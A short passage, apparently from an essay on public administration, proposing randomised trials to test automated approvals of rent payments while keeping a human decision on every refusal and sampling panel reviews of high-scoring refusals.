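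Some of these trials would be hard to justify, because an office should not automate refusals at random if it has good reason to think that people will wrongly lose their rent money. It could more safely test full automation on proposed payments by paying a random half at once, sending the other half to the panel first, and checking both halves later. For refusals, it could keep a human decision in every case and add a panel review to a random sample of those that would normally skip it. Oakes's office would then learn how many mistakes the panel finds among refusals that score above 80, and whether finding them is worth the panel's time.
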